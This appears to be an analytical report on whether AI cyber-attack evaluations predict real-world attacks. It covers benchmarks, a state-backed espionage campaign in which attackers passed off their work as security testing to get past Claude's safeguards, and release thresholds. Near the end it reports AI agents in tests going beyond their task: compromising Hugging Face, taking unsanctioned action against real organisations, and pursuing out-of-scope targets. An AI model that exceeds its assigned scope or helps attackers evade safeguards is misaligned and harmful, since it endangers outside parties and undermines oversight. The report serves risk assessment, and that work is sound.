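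Incalmo obtained at least one critical asset in 37 of 40 emulated networks, but on the real network it stalled while gathering information and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid task structure. The failure shows that a system can do very well across dozens of emulated networks and still fail on a real one. It doesn't discredit the earlier result, because they ran Incalmo with a different model and the emulated networks were smaller, with at most 50 machines each.

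ARTEMIS missed some flaws that the professionals found. The researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail about four of them, with up to two hours per attempt. It found each one at least once, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but often didn't know where to look. It also tended to report a minor problem and move on. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS reported only lesser faults on the same system. On an older server that modern browsers refused to open, both versions of ARTEMIS succeeded using text commands after the professionals had given up.

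Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which beat five of the ten professionals. The version that came second overall cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the scores are probably higher than they would have been against an active defence, by an unknown amount. The number of approvals each participant received would be better evidence about real attacks than the ranking is. The participants also did not have to steal data or maintain access, and the scoring did not penalise false reports. The study therefore measures how well agents find flaws in a real network with the owner's help, which is closer to a penetration tester's job than an intruder's.

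No later published study seems to have repeated the comparison with the models of late 2026. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to run such evaluations. Evaluators keep an up-to-date list of the flaws in a complex target, use a language model to match an agent's reports to the list, and repeat the test to see what the agent finds over several runs. Five of the six authors work for Ethiack, which sells security testing, but their complaint that benchmarks give little guidance about real targets agrees with the ARTEMIS results.

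### Flaws in real software

Some tests avoid most of the sim-to-real gap by using the same products that organisations use. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, a model gets current software or hardware and a security objective, with no planted flaw or prepared route to the objective. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
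|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Below the Elite level, predicted difficulty was a poor guide to how well the models did. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. If specialists can't predict which products a model will break, a company can't assume it is safe just because its systems look harder to attack than those in a test.

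Astra found several previously unknown flaws along the way. One, in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, let anyone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands on it. Another let an app on an up-to-date mobile device change text messages that it had permission only to read. Astra also broke into part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such a break-in.

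OpenAI reports stronger results from its own tests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it says the model found new flaws that let it escape a hardened browser's sandbox and go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, as noted earlier, saw no success against fully hardened targets. "Hardened" is a loose term, so the targets may not have been comparable, and the experts who led OpenAI's assessment may also have given the model more help.

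Memorisation is less of a concern here than in the older gyms, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that hadn't been reported. OpenAI did worry about memorisation in ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws on which Astra scored 100 per cent, so it built a new set from 20 more recently published flaws in a browser's script engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws that it discovered during the test.

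This is the best evidence that a skill shown in a test carries over, because the database flaw it found is real. But an intruder can use the flaw only against an organisation that runs the database on a server the intruder can reach, so the discovery raises *a* in the formula above only for those organisations.

### Novices with agents

Another worry is that agents will let unskilled people attack organisations they could never have attacked before. RAND, an American research organisation, first tested this with people, including novices and technically skilled users, who had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges.

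In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using two models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

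The title is slightly stronger than the experiment supports, because RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves in the second round. A novice who can install Claude Code could probably type the same prompts, but would still have to choose a victim and find somewhere to launch the attack from, and would probably not know what to do when a security team responded. Sperisen and colleagues accept that tests like theirs leave out any help defenders get from AI, and call for environments with active defenders.

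In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that another model had left behind on the target system. The researchers treat this as a warning about cleaning up only partly after an intrusion. It also means that at least one measured time or cost is for an attack that didn't start on a clean system.

### Attacks on real organisations

The best-documented case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which passed its attacks off to Claude Code as legitimate security testing. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

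Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from gathering information to attacking, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In those minutes, the person made decisions that most tests either make for the agent or leave out, so the AI's share of the work is weak evidence of what it could have done alone.

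Claude's reports also included credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and ARTEMIS had the same weakness on the university network.

Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring, then closed the accounts and warned victims. The attackers were vulnerable because they used a model that Anthropic hosted, and no test measures this weakness. A group running a capable model on its own computers would not have had it.

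By late 2026, people were playing a smaller part in some attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system succeeded on its own but left obvious traces, because such tools give up stealth for speed. Doing so can make an attack more likely to finish. If defenders have a 20 per cent chance per hour of stopping a noisy attack that takes two hours, and a 5 per cent chance per hour of stopping a quiet one that takes 20 hours, the noisy attack finishes 64 per cent of the time and the quiet one only 36 per cent. In ITPro, a Google analyst cites criminals who completed a mass exploitation campaign in six hours, and expects others to prefer attacks that finish before defenders can respond.

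Other reports give less detail. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, which would make this the first such case it has caught, and it may have stopped the attack before it began. Townsend (2026) reports in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data. *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), from the trade site Beinsure, reports that over 1,200 websites were attacked and over 100 breached, with some successful intrusions costing about $50. If those figures are right, about one attempt in twelve worked, and a criminal would profit greatly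 from a success rate that would be poor in a test range.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports, lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used, or probably used, AI. AI ran 25 attacks on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and assisted a person in the other 197. The autonomous and semi-autonomous attacks made up 13 of the 80 attacks in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. Only 57 of the 289 attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers.

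These counts can't be turned into a success rate, because people seldom report failed attacks. They also over-represent careless attackers. If some agents were already good at hiding, their attacks would be the least likely to appear in the list, so AI attacks may seem noisy partly because noisy attacks are easier to notice.

Models have also acted against outside systems without being asked. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the same month, agents in a British test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, reports 19 such actions in 122 attempts. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

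The Hugging Face incident shows that skills developed or measured in tests can work against a real organisation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) takes it as a sign that models are getting better at complex operations, particularly without their safeguards. The British incident shows that attempts on real targets can also fail. Neither incident provides a success rate, and the figure of 19 in 122 measures how often agents went beyond their task, not how capable they were.

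### Errors in both directions

A test overstates an agent's chances when its designers have planted a route, because a real organisation may have no route that the attacker can find in the time available. Testing an agent without defenders also overstates its chances, as it did for Zero Energy and on the university network.

Other features of tests make agents look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. GPT-5 scored below every professional in the study when it ran in CyAgent, but it beat half of them when it ran in ARTEMIS. An evaluator who tried only CyAgent would have underestimated the model without knowing it. Testing an agent alone also gives little evidence of how well it would work with a person. Five of the 11 reports from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were wrong, but a person could probably have discarded most of the wrong ones quickly, much as the people behind the espionage campaign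 checked Claude's claims.

The July incidents may have added to this error. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident, and it now controls that access more tightly and monitors tests as they run. These precautions are sensible, but an agent that can't look up documentation or fetch a tool may do worse in a test than the same agent working for a criminal.

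The errors don't cancel out, because they apply to different attackers. A novice who points an agent at a well-defended bank will probably do worse than the test result suggests, while an intelligence service with specialists, money and months to work will probably do better. Even a large overestimate of success against each target may not matter much for a criminal who attacks a thousand small companies.

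### From a test result to a release decision

Developers must decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how attackers will use it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, ties that decision to thresholds called "High" and "Critical". GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, reached only "High", according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at "Critical". OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and planned to give a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities before other defenders.

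An undefended test is more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for forecasting. If a model fails with a generous budget, a good harness and no defenders, it will probably also fail against a defended organisation, so the developer has some grounds for treating it as less dangerous. If it succeeds, the developer can't rule out that it is dangerous. Tests that understate a model's ability are therefore the bigger problem for a release decision, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. A weak harness or a small budget would undermine any inference from the model's failure.

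The threshold's condition about unknown flaws requires success in "many" hardened systems without human help. The published evidence, though impressive, does not show this. OpenAI describes success against only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, in assessments that experts led, and does not say how much the experts contributed. The designation may rest on further tests, and it was surely the cautious choice. AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, which bears on the other condition, came more than two months later.

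Releasing a model at this level requires a further inference, from tests of the safeguards to their effect on real attackers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

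1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker needs much more than a single answer to complete an attack. OpenAI also has classifiers that check conversations and monitoring that can flag suspicious accounts. But the refusal rate alone gives little idea of how long a determined attacker would need, and it would help to know how often attackers get past all these safeguards together.

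A model that acts without authorisation is a separate danger because it needs no malicious user. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test for this that placed tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra pursued them in none. Astra was not involved in the incident, so Hugging Face was compromised without any model that OpenAI had designated "Critical". OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the compromise. Evaluators often switch such safeguards off to measure what a model can do, which leaves the isolation of the test network as the main protection for everyone outside it.
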